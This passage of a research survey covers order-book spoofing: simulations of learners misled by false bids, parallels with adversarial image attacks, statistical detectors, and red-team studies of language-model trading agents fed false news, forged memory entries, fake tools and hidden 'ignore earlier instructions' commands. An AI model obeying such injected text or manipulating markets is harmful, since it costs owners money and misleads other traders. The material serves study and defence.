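*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) studied the same question with programs that trade through an order book. Each simulated market has 28 or 65 traders, who receive imprecise estimates of the asset's value and place orders for one unit at a time over 10,000 steps. The researchers varied how much the value fluctuates and how imprecise the estimates are, which gave nine environments for each number of traders.

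Traders can ignore the order book or learn from it. A learner that wants to sell estimates its chance of success at a price P as

(completed sales and bids at P or above) / (completed sales and bids at P or above + unsold offers at P or below)

A learner that wants to sell chooses the price with the best combination of profit and estimated chance of success. False bids near the best price raise that estimate, so the learner asks for more. Learners that want to buy use a similar formula, so the false bids lead them to bid more.

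The spoofer arrives at step 1,000 and keeps a false bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid. Genuine orders on one side of the book total only 12 units on average in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one.

Before adding the spoofer, the researchers searched for stable mixtures of strategies, in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy on the list. These mixtures included learners in 16 of the 18 settings. The researchers then ran each of these markets 20,000 times with the spoofer and 20,000 times without, keeping arrivals and values identical within each pair of runs, which let them measure the effect of the false bids directly.

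| Traders | Change in learners' combined gains | Change in other traders' combined gains | Largest possible gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | −184 | +19 | 18,389 |
| 65 | −238 | +40 | 43,526 |

Prices rose in every setting tested. The learners lost the equivalent of about 1% of the possible gains from trade in the smaller market and about 0.5% in the larger one. Traders who ignored the book benefited a little by selling to learners who overpaid.

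When the traders could choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer of them learned from the order book. Some still did in most settings, and markets with these traders still produced larger total gains than markets without them. In this simulation, then, it is often reasonable to keep using the order book and accept some losses to spoofers, which supports what Citadel's witness said about book pressure.

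The evidence that the spoofer profits is weaker. A trader who bought one unit, placed false bids and then sold made 206.1 on average in the smaller market, compared with 201.8 without the false bids. This gain of 4.3 depends on the assumption that the spoofer reacts instantly, so that the false bids never trade. A single fill of 200 unwanted units could cost far more.

Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy that changes the input. The exchange hides the orders at the best one, two or four prices on each side, so a spoofer must place false orders further away to influence the display. This greatly reduced price distortion. Learning generally remained worthwhile when one or two price levels were hidden, but hiding more could lead traders to abandon it, especially when the asset's value changed quickly and the orders were out of date by the time they became visible.

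### What image attacks exploit

The deceived traders in these models draw sensible conclusions from misleading evidence, whereas an image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon is wrong even though the picture still contains everything needed to recognise the panda.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced such mistakes to patterns that predict the right answer well but that people do not use. Take a problem with two possible answers, and let y be 1 or −1 for the correct one. A pattern f is useful if it tends to agree with y:

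average of y × f(x) > 0

It is also robust if it still tends to agree with y after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to each input:

average of [lowest possible y × f(x + δ)] > 0

Classifiers learn any useful pattern, robust or not, because ordinary training rewards only accuracy. An attacker can then reverse the fragile ones.

To test this, they slightly altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, so that an existing classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the pictures to match. To a person, most of the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. A new classifier trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for random guessing. In another version, all the pictures in a class were given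 the label of the same other class, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier trained on those pictures still scored 43.7%. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

Order-book imbalance is a useful pattern but not a robust one. It helped to predict the next price move in all ten stocks that Gould and Bonart studied, and 4,500 false shares are enough to reverse it. But human traders use it too. A better image classifier could, in principle, rely more on the shapes that people see. A trading model has no equivalent, because the public book does not show what the person behind an order plans to do. Better training alone is therefore less likely to solve the problem for trading models than for image classifiers.

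Later researchers have disputed parts of this explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are as useful as ordinary ones, because a useful pattern should also help with other kinds of learning. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue that some attacks, which they call "adversarial bugs", exploit a blind spot in one particular trained model rather than any pattern in the data.

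Crawford and colleagues applied small rotations, crops and colour changes to altered images, the same kinds of changes they had used in training. After these changes, images from a standard attack kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Images designed to mislead only one model returned to their original label 85.7% of the time. Weak attacks relied more on bugs, and stronger ones mostly on patterns in the data.

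Trading models seem to have both kinds of weakness. The one-share orders that confused DeepLOB exploited something close to a bug, though the fault was in the data format rather than in one trained model. False orders that change the imbalance exploit a pattern that does predict prices.

### Where the resemblance holds

In other respects, attacks on images are a good guide. Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between models because models trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns. Of the five types of network they compared, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the easiest to mislead with alterations computed on a different network. Trading firms are at least as exposed to such attacks, since they buy the same data from the same exchanges. Orders that mislead one program through the order-book imbalance will probably mislead others that use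 it.

The idea of a universal perturbation also comes from image research. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that one barely visible alteration could make a classifier mislabel most photographs, and that it worked well on other networks. Goldblum and colleagues' precomputed orders apply the same idea to order books, though less reliably.

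Attacks on physical objects are closer still to order-book manipulation. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They could not alter the background or know in advance the distance and angle from which a camera would see the sign, and they could use only colours that a printer can reproduce, so they searched for one design that worked across many photographs and simulated conditions. The stickers were visible but looked like graffiti, much as a false order looks like ordinary trading. The classifier misread the sign as the one the researchers had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

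Eykholt and colleagues had built that classifier themselves, and products on the market have proved harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four commercial car models, using attacks computed on publicly available classifiers. Only two of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car worked (6.7%), whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer attacks. One likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed whenever the car could detect it. Making the car detect a sign that isn't there is easier, because one false detection is enough.

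A program that sells as soon as the imbalance drops has the same weakness as a car that accepts one false detection. Its owner could make it wait until the drop has lasted for some time. A spoofer would then have to leave the false orders in the book longer, and more of them might trade. If the share filled grew in proportion to time, leaving the orders in place ten times as long would raise it from 0.5% to 5%, close to the break-even point in the earlier calculation. But the imbalance predicts only the next price move, and a program that waits may miss it.

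The 2020 and 2021 attacks on trading models may likewise be less reliable against a firm's complete system, including any other checks it makes before trading.

### Misleading orders meant to be filled

Cancelling orders makes manipulation cheap. Williams and Skrzypacz point out that in some older theories, where every order trades, the manipulator first loses money by trading in the wrong direction and must recover it over several later rounds. A spoofer who cancels in time loses nothing on the false order and can profit from the next trade. A manipulator who lets every order trade therefore needs either more money and patience or a market that responds in an exploitable way, as Timber Hill's program did when it changed its prices in response to tiny trades.

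Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, show that a learning program can find such an opportunity by itself. In their simulated market, a purchase of v shares permanently raises the price by

θ × v^δ

and a sale lowers it by the same formula. θ is a constant, and δ is 0.1, so large trades move the price only slightly more than small ones. Ten purchases of one share each raise the price by 10θ. Selling all ten at once lowers it by only about 1.26θ. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and then sell near the raised price. A separate cost, which grows with the square of each trade's size, limits how far the trader can take this.

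The program must start and finish with no shares, so it can profit on average only through its own effect on the price. Its designers did not give it the formula for that effect. When prices were moderately volatile, it learned profitable manipulation even from limited data, and did better than a conventional method that had the correct formula but had to estimate the constants. In calm markets the conventional method did better, and in very volatile ones neither found the opportunity. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes a similar result, in which one learning program trading among simulated retail investors who follow each other develops manipulation cycles that nobody programmed.

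The market in Tsaknaki and colleagues' study follows a fixed rule, whereas Timber Hill changed its program after losing money, so the opportunity may be rarer or shorter-lived in practice. But where it exists, many of the usual signs of spoofing are absent. A trader using this method could have every order filled, which would give an order-to-trade ratio of 100%, lower than that of some of the honest firms in Coscia's trial. The exchange would see many small purchases followed by a few large sales, the same pattern an honest investor would produce by building up a holding gradually and selling it quickly after bad news.

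An investigator would have difficulty bringing a spoofing case under US futures law, even with proof that the trader meant to mislead other programs, because the trader never intended to cancel the orders.

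## Detecting manipulative orders with statistical models, 2020 to 2026

Exchanges' alert rules look for signs people already associate with spoofing, such as lopsided size and quick cancellation. Researchers have tried to improve on these rules with statistical models. Some train a classifier on examples of spoofing. Others train an anomaly detector on ordinary trading and flag whatever doesn't fit. A few calculate whether an order would be profitable as a spoof, which they can do as soon as it arrives, without waiting for a cancellation.

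### A classifier trained in an artificial market

A classifier needs examples with known answers, and a record of real orders doesn't show which ones were false. Researchers who simulate a market know which orders are false because they programmed the spoofer. *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques*, by Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia, uses a simulation with 1,000 investors who trade on a share's underlying value, 100 traders who follow buying or selling pressure in the order book, and one spoofer who manipulates the market about five times a day.

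Their classifier describes each order by its price, size, type and side, and by the gap between the best bid and offer when it arrived. It classifies a new order using the labels of the three most similar orders in its training data. The training data contained 2,125,222 simulated orders, of which 8,530 were false. In tests on other simulated orders, the classifier missed 1.39% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 0.0006% of the honest ones.

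The researchers then ran it on 1,499,445 real orders for Air France-KLM shares from three days of trading on Euronext Paris in June 2016, and it flagged 39 of them.

If spoofing had been as common as in the simulation, the classifier should have flagged about 6,000 orders instead of 39. Either spoofers were much less active in this share, or their orders did not resemble the simulated ones. Nobody knows which, because the real orders have no labels. Veryzhenko and colleagues give a table of results for the real data, with 38 spoofs correctly identified and 13 false alarms. Those add up to 51 alerts, not 39, and the table's entries total 2,125,222, which is the number of simulated training orders. They seem to have applied the error rates from the simulation to the wrong total. If those rates held for the real orders, about nine of the 39 alerts would be false.

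They also report an overall accuracy of 99.375%. A program that never flagged anything would do slightly better, at about 99.6%, because so few of the simulated orders were false.

The classifier evaluates each order separately, without data on the trader's other orders or on whether the trader later cancelled. It learned to identify false orders by their large size and distance from the market price, because the simulated spoofer's orders had those features. It would probably have missed Cerisano's false orders, which were small and set new best prices.

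Simulation lets other traders react to the spoofer. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) uses a fully simulated market for this reason, whereas an earlier study it describes inserted artificial spoofs into historical data for four stocks.

### Learning what normal trading looks like

*Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lin and Yang, 2025) presents an anomaly detector for layering. Lin and Yang inserted artificial spoofs into Nasdaq order books for Cisco, Tesla and Intel from 2 January 2015. Each spoof had one genuine order and 10 to 15 false orders spread over the five best prices on the other side. Together, the false orders were five or six times the size of an average order, and they disappeared 100 to 500 milliseconds after the genuine order traded.

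Their detector works in stages. One neural network compresses the five price levels into a short list of numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the original. A second network combines that list with 13 hand-picked measurements, such as recent trade sizes and cancellations, and summarises 25 consecutive events. The researchers trained the second network to minimise

loss = (1 − α) × reconstruction error + α × contrastive loss

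The contrastive loss is low when the summaries of manipulated sequences are close to one another and far from those of normal sequences. The constant α sets the weight of this loss relative to accurate reconstruction. Finally, a standard anomaly detector draws a boundary around the summaries of normal trading and flags anything outside it.

These results are for the best of the six types of network tested. Recall is the share of manipulated orders that the detector found, and precision is the share of its alerts that were correct.

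| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reconstruction error alone | 73.3% | 23.8% |
| Lin and Yang's method | 95.2% | 40.2% |

The improvement required some labelled orders. The training set contained 388 manipulated orders among 1.24 million, and the contrastive training failed unless the researchers showed the network the manipulated ones far more often than they occurred in the data.

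Five of the six networks also had more difficulty detecting layering than false orders at a single price. Giving a network the raw order book did not necessarily help. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall over all alert thresholds, the best network scored 0.508 with the 13 measurements alone, 0.470 with the raw book added, and 0.675 with the compressed version added. The full book contains evidence of layering, but also a lot of irrelevant movement.

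### Why most alerts would be false

In Lin and Yang's test data, 5% of the orders were manipulated. Spoofing is presumably much rarer in most real markets, and a detector's precision depends heavily on how rare it is.

Suppose an exchange examines 10 million trading episodes, of which 100 are spoofs. A detector catches 90% of the spoofs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest episodes:

true alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

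false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only 90 of about 10,090 alerts (0.9%) are correct, so an analyst would have to investigate about 112 alerts for each spoof found. Catching all 100 spoofs instead of 90 would hardly raise that percentage. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 111,000 honest episodes.

The same arithmetic applies to Lin and Yang's detector. Its published results imply that it flagged about 7.5% of the honest orders in the test. If it kept that rate in a market where 0.03% of orders were manipulated, as in the training data, its precision would fall from 40% to about 0.4%. Lin and Yang chose to treat a missed spoof as much worse than a false alarm. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more spoofs.

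*Detecting market manipulation with dual-branch self-supervised learning* (Dai, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate 47% lower than the next-best method's on 25 cases of manipulation in Chinese shares. This is a useful gain, but the same reduction in the example above would still leave about 5,250 false alerts and a precision of 1.7%.

Grouping alerts by trader should help more. An honest trader with 1,000 episodes would trigger one false alert on average, whereas a spoofer with 50 spoofs would trigger about 45 alerts. If false alerts fell at random, almost no honest trader would trigger ten or more.

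False alerts cluster on market makers, whose routine price changes produce fills followed by cancellations all day. A market maker therefore accumulates alerts much as a spoofer does. Changing the examples of normal trading used to train the detector doesn't fully solve this. If the training data contains many market makers, the detector may treat their frequent cancellations as normal and miss a spoofer who trades similarly, but if it contains few, the detector may flag every market maker.

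Knowing who placed each order makes it easier to tell spoofing from legitimate orders, but most researchers work with anonymous data. *Learning Not to Spoof* mentions one exception, in which researchers obtained Brazilian brokerage records that labeled each trader with a consistent code. They found that a simple decision tree designed by experts could identify likely spoofing.

### Labels made by rules

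Some researchers write a rule that labels orders as spoofs and then train a model on the labels. Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, did this for five securities on five American exchanges. Their network distinguished buy-side from sell-side spoofing with 91% accuracy. When they added sequences without spoofing, accuracy fell only to 86%, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 80% to 46%.

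They tested the network on labels from a slightly different version of the same algorithm, so the results show how well the network imitates a rule that may be wrong. They propose that experts review the sequences the network flags, and that software then rank new alerts by their similarity to those the experts confirmed. This would use scarce expert time well, but they had not yet tested it.

A labelling rule can also miss whole types of spoofing. *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model* (2021) uses a rule that labels cancelled orders as spoofs only if they were close to the best price and preceded a rise in volatility. The researchers labelled by hand some orders on the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken that they considered spoofs but the rule had missed. A model trained on these labels would probably not flag layering far from the best price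 or a spoof that nobody reacted to, although US law bans both in futures markets.

*Generative Dynamic Graph Representation Learning for Conspiracy Spoofing Detection* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting spoofing by several traders working together. The method represents transactions as points in a network and connects related ones. A trained model estimates the probability that each unlabelled transaction is abnormal and labels it a spoof if that probability exceeds a threshold. A second model then learns from the labelled network, including how each transaction relates to its neighbours.

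Training a second model on the first one's labels lets Xiang and colleagues use far more data than investigators could label, but the second model may also learn the first one's mistakes. The researchers report that their method beat earlier ones and is used in one of the world's largest trading markets. One of the researchers works at the China Futures Market Monitoring Center.

### Labels from cases already caught

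Enforcement records provide better labels, but only for manipulation that someone noticed. In a July 2025 order, India's securities regulator accused the trading firm Jane Street of manipulating BANKNIFTY, an index of bank shares, on 18 days. According to the regulator, the firm's aggressive trading in the shares moved the index in favour of its large options positions. The order is interim and contested. Like Avalon's second scheme, the alleged method used real trades, so a detector for it cannot rely on cancellations.

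Chen and Hybinette (2026), in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, tested anomaly detectors against these dates. They trained a neural network to reconstruct data from 2022, when the regulator had identified no manipulation, and treated a poor reconstruction as a sign of unusual trading. The data covered each option's price, its implied volatility, and how quickly its sensitivity to the index was changing. They set the alert threshold using 2023 data, then tested the network on 209 days in 2024.

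The network flagged 41 days, including all ten the regulator had identified. Choosing 41 days at random would have caught about two of them. A version that adjusted for market volatility raised only 26 alerts but missed three of the ten days.

What happened on the other 31 days is unknown. The regulator had first picked the 30 most profitable days for close examination, so its list may omit less profitable manipulation. If any of it occurred on those 31 days, the network's precision is higher than the apparent 24%. Chen and Hybinette found that the same measurements had triggered the confirmed and unconfirmed alerts, in almost the same proportions. This is consistent with some manipulation having gone unlisted, but they acknowledge that any extreme day might look similar to a detector with only three inputs. Two of the unconfirmed alerts fell on 4 and 5 June 2024, around the announcement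 of India's general election results.

Ordinary volatility can also hide manipulation. In the regulator's main example, the trading followed earnings news that made the market open sharply lower, so the purchases could look like bargain hunting.

A detector tuned in one market may also fail in another. When the researchers studied thinly traded American shares from a 2026 SEC case, the speed of price changes was hardly better than chance at identifying the days of alleged manipulation. The shape of the price movement, a rise followed by a quick fall, worked much better. Comparing a day of alleged manipulation with another day, this measure ranked the first higher 91% of the time for one share and 81% for another.

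Detectors trained or tuned on enforcement records learn to find the kinds of manipulation that regulators already know how to find. Manipulators also adapt to detectors they know about, so past cases become a less reliable guide over time. There are no enforcement cases to learn from for adversarial order flow designed by an optimiser.

### Would the order have paid as a spoof?

A detector based on a spoofer's costs and gains does not need labelled spoofs. Tao and colleagues, whose simple cost model appeared earlier, apply this idea to a trader who places false offers and then buys. The order book should look unusually sell-heavy just before the purchase and return to normal once the trader cancels the offers. They therefore compare the imbalance before roughly the last 100 purchases with the usual pattern before a purchase and with the pattern their model predicts if someone has placed the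 most profitable false offers. If the recent data stays closer to the model's prediction for more than ten purchases in a row, their method marks the period as suspicious.

In a test on ten Toronto stocks during one week in June 2017, the model flagged few periods in most of them. It flagged more in TD, a heavily traded bank stock, but calculated that spoofing TD would not have been worthwhile most of the time. This profit calculation removed most of the TD alerts and left one significant episode, though no one knows whether the removed alerts were false.

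Fabre and Challet score each order separately. They begin with the fact that orders tend to arrive in bursts, because one order prompts others. A self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, describes this with a rate of arrival that jumps after every order and then fades:

rate at time t = μ + Σ α × exp(−β × (t − tᵢ))

μ is the background rate, and the sum covers all earlier orders, which arrived at times tᵢ. Each one raises the rate by α, and β sets how quickly the effect fades. Fabre and Challet build their measures of order flow from such processes, using several speeds of fading to capture both very recent activity and longer trends. The measures also take account of each order's size and its distance from the best price. They found that distance matters a great deal for the next price move, so a detector that ignores it describes the market poorly.

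They then trained a neural network to turn these measures into a probability distribution for the next mid-price move. A distribution is more useful here than a single forecast because a spoofer may gain from a likely small move but lose heavily on an unlikely large one.

Finally, they use the network to compare what a spoofer would expect to pay with and without the false order:

expected gain = expected cost without the false order − expected cost with it

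The cost of trading with the false order includes the risk that someone fills it. If the expected gain is positive, the order could have worked as a spoof, and the detector flags it.

In the earlier example from Tao and colleagues, a false offer cut the chance of a rise from 0.5 to 0.3. If that offer has a 10% chance of being filled, the buyer's expected cost falls by 0.7, from 21 to 20.3, so the detector flags the order. If it has a 90% chance, the expected cost rises to 21.1, so the order passes.

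The network is small enough to score an order in under 100 microseconds. The false offers in the earlier surveillance log lasted about 300 milliseconds, or 3,000 times as long, so an exchange could identify such orders while they were still in the book.

Fabre and Challet applied the rule to cryptocurrency orders from 4 to 7 December 2024 and found that 31% of the large ones could have spoofed the market. That figure is not a count of actual spoofs, because the rule doesn't check whether the trader had a genuine order on the other side or planned to cancel. An investor who really wants to sell a large amount will also trigger it if other traders are likely to react.

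An exchange could use the rule as a first filter and then check what else the same account was doing. The filter would also work on types of spoofing that no regulator has prosecuted, because the network learns from price moves, which are plentiful, rather than from past cases. But measuring how many spoofs it misses would still require labeled examples of spoofing.

### Using a trading model's own response

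Fabre and Challet's network estimates how the whole market will respond to an order. A trading firm could ask the same question about its own model. This is an extension of their idea, and no published study appears to have tested it. Whenever an order arrived, the firm would run its model twice:

score = forecast with the new order − forecast without it

In the first spoofing example, the 4,500 false shares would lower the chance of a price rise from about 50% to 12% on Gould and Bonart's curve for Microsoft, a score of about −38 percentage points. An offer of 100 shares would lower the chance only to about 45%.

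The firm could also compare each score with the money the sender had put at risk. A large response to a tiny order suggests a fault in the model, like the ones in Timber Hill's program and DeepLOB. A chart of score against order size would have shown both faults, without any information about who was trading or why. The method is attractive for adversarial order flow mainly because the score is the same whether or not the sender intends to cancel.

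For the same reason, the score cannot distinguish honest orders from misleading ones. A large genuine offer should change the forecast, and a firm that ignored every high-scoring order would lose much of the information it gets from the order book. It could instead trade smaller amounts when its forecast depends heavily on one recent order, though it would miss some good opportunities.

Sequences of small orders, like the ones Goldblum and colleagues computed in advance, are harder to score. Each order may barely change the forecast, so the firm would need to remove the whole group to see its effect. But the public feed does not show which orders belong together. The exchange knows who sent each order but does not have the firm's model. The firm could keep its model private and send the exchange a list of the times when its forecast swung sharply just before a losing trade. If one account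 had repeatedly placed orders just before those times and traded against the firm just after them, the exchange would have a reason to investigate it.

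## Language-model trading agents and false inputs, 2025 to 2026

The forecasting models that Goldblum and colleagues attacked read only numbers. A trading agent built on a language model can also read news and social media, use outside tools, keep notes on its past decisions and place trades for its owner. There are therefore several ways to mislead such an agent without placing false orders, and most of them leave no trace in an exchange's records.

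### Agents with real accounts

In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use outside data and services. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information, a technology news site. Robinhood (2026) reports that by 29 September the total was over 150,000 and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account each day, but a use can be a simple price check, so the figure doesn't measure how much the agents trade.

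Robinhood also announced agents built into its own app, for customers without technical knowledge. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the customer picks an OpenAI or Anthropic model and types an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a task, such as checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold.

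These agents can spend only the money in a separate account, and the customer must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Customers who connect an outside agent can also let it trade without their approval.

Roberts reports that eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect agents too. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, name RockAlpha and Composer as platforms where agents manage real money. Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts still equal only about half a percent of its roughly 29 million customers.

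### What an agent reads

The tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the first weeks of the service, include real-time quotes for up to 20 shares at a time, the account's holdings and its buying power. Customers of the newer service can also subscribe to outside data, including a tracker of social-media chatter about thousands of stocks for $8 a month. Someone could falsify each kind of input in a different way:

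| Input | How to falsify it | What the attacker needs | Trace of the deception at the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices | Place orders or trades that move them | A brokerage account and money | Every order and trade |
| Price data on its way to the agent | Replace it with false data | Control of the data feed | None |
| News and social media | Publish a false report | A public account | None |
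| Tools | Substitute a fake tool for a real one | Control of a tool the agent uses | None |
| Memory and account records | Alter the files, or plant text that the agent will save | Access to the owner's system, or a way to reach the agent with text | None |

In every case the exchange still records the agent's trades and any trade the attacker makes to profit from them. For example, an attacker might sell a company's shares short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) before publishing bad news about the company. Investigators could look for that sale, but they would have to connect it with a post on a website instead of other orders.

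False news is in one respect easier to prosecute than false orders, because a person who invents a chief executive's arrest has no defence comparable to spoofers' claim that their orders were real.

### Tampering with tools and records

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, tested what happens when someone interferes with an agent's own systems. They replayed the prices of about 100 large Nasdaq companies from one October to two kinds of agent, each with $5,000 to invest. The flexible agent decided for itself which tools to use and when. The fixed-stage agent always went through analysis, decision and execution in that order. The researchers altered one thing at a time and measured the return over the month:

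| What the researchers altered | Flexible agent | Fixed-stage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.81% | 0.91% to 0.99% |
| Current holdings, as reported to the agent | 9.83% | −61.02% |
| Stored history of past trades | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| The agent's instructions | 0.89% | 0.57% |

The 61% loss occurred because the software kept falsely reporting that the fixed-stage agent owned a share. The agent responded by selling, and because the test allowed short selling, each sale increased its short position. Its positions averaged about six and a half times its capital in a rising market.

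The flexible agent received the opposite false input, that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. The price rose, and the agent made more money than it had without the attack. An owner who checked only the account's return would not have noticed a problem.

In another test the researchers replaced the flexible agent's price and news tools with fakes. On 22 October the fake tools showed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, drops of about 60%, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the tools showed a full recovery, and the agent sold everything to lock in a profit that existed only in the false data. A day later it still counted nine Apple shares among its holdings and made no trades.

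Yan and colleagues give one result per condition from a single month, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also ignore trading costs. The largest loss depended on unlimited short selling, so it could not have happened in Robinhood's agent accounts at launch, where agents could place only "long" orders, not short sales. A program that compared the agent's supposed holdings with the broker's records before every trade would also have detected the deception, unless the attacker had tampered with that check too.

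An attacker may be able to alter an agent's memory without breaking into the owner's system. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading agents. One of them, TradingAgents, has more than 100,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. It saves text written by the language model in a log of past decisions, and the model can reproduce the marker that separates entries. A planted news item could therefore lead the model to write a forged entry with a false lesson for later trades. Two other agents, ContestTrade and FinRobot, run code written by the model directly on the owner's computer, so a malicious headline could cause a program to run there. Wang and Saxena did not carry out these attacks.

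### False prices

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, altered the prices that agents read. They gave each agent historical cryptocurrency data in several versions, one with random noise and another with false versions of the signals that popular trading rules look for. They then scored its trading from 0 to 100, mostly on returns and risk. These are four of the models they tested:

| Model | Unaltered data | Random noise | False trading signals |
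|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 49.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 32.7 |

Seven of the 12 models (eight of 13, according to the abstract) had scores like Grok's, between about 32 and 34 on every version of the data. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded, or bought once and held. An agent that ignores prices is unaffected by false ones, but it also can't react to real changes, so this kind of robustness is of little use to its owner. A benchmark that measured only the drop in score would rank such an agent among the safest.

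The false signals were not a strong attack. Four of the five models that traded actively scored higher with them than without. The researchers wrote the signals in advance to confuse common trading rules, whereas Goldblum and colleagues calculated which orders would most harm a particular model. Each model ran only once on six cryptocurrency tasks, so a difference of a few points means little. Gemma's 28-point drop is stronger evidence of an effect, but it came from random noise rather than the false signals.

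### False news

Publishing a false report is the cheapest of these attacks. Rizvani and colleagues altered one day of headlines by swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets and adding hidden text, changes that human readers would miss. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that this cut a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

Wang and Saxena's agent asks GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive OpenAI model, whether to buy, sell or hold one of 15 American stocks. The model receives recent prices, some news and technical indicators, which are statistics calculated from past prices. The researchers added one invented item, written in ordinary sentences, to the news and counted a success if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. When they repeated the decisions 150 times without an invented item, nothing changed, so the successes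 were not random variation.

| Text added to the news | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79.1% |
| False technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that opinion has turned | 50.7% |
| Commands, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions | 13.8% |

The agent mostly ignored hidden commands because they conflicted with its task of trading on news. False news did not conflict with that task, so security tests that try only hidden commands would miss most of the danger.

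Invented reports that the chief executive had been arrested overnight, or that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, worked every time on all 15 stocks. In a test on three stocks, surrounding a false report with up to 240 other headlines made no difference, though the added headlines were general economic news and none contradicted the report.

In one test, removing either the named source or the word "BREAKING" from the arrest report cut the success rate from 100% to zero, but the researchers tested only one stock, with five repeats. In their simulation study, however, they gave three newer models 300 shares of a company and an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating it. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. Already owning the shares may have made these agents quicker to act on bad news than agents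 deciding whether to buy.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 were harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini on the five strongest attacks. They changed their decisions 44% and 45% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o always rejected the false indicators, which contradicted the real ones in its input, but specific false events, which it had nothing to check against, still fooled it 93% of the time.

In most of the tests, the researchers marked the false item as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never acted on it. When they presented the same items as ordinary headlines, Claude changed its decision 46% of the time.

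In the simulation study, Wang and Saxena also replayed real hoaxes to the three newer models. All three models sold all their shares in response to the fake press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. When shown a fake 2013 tweet that reported explosions at the White House and an injury to Barack Obama, Luna almost always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Obama, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently memorized the old hoax, which would not help it detect a new one.

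A changed decision does not always cost the owner money. In a two-month replay of six stocks, repeated false good news left the agent's $10,000 account an average of $1,309 higher than it would have been without the attack, largely because one of the stocks, Micron, did well. Repeated false bad news left it $309 lower. Each false good-news item still made the agent commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in cash and credit. An attacker who could trade ahead of many such agents would know which way they were about to move the price.

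### Would spoofing fool these agents?

None of these experiments placed false orders in an order book. Wang and Saxena exclude spoofing and layering from their news study because they see these tactics as attacks on the exchange's mechanics rather than on the agent's reasoning. That distinction is doubtful because the agent is instructed to treat both orders and headlines as evidence.

In the experiments, GPT-4o rejected false indicators because they contradicted the market data. A spoofer changes the market data itself, which suggests the model would have no contradiction to detect.

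Speed is on the agent's side, oddly because the agent is slow. Wang and Saxena measured TradingAgents and found that it took more than 240 seconds to make one decision. Suppose such an agent looks at the market once every 240 seconds. The false offers in the earlier surveillance log stood for about 0.3 seconds, so the chance that the agent would see them is

0.3 / 240 ≈ 0.1%

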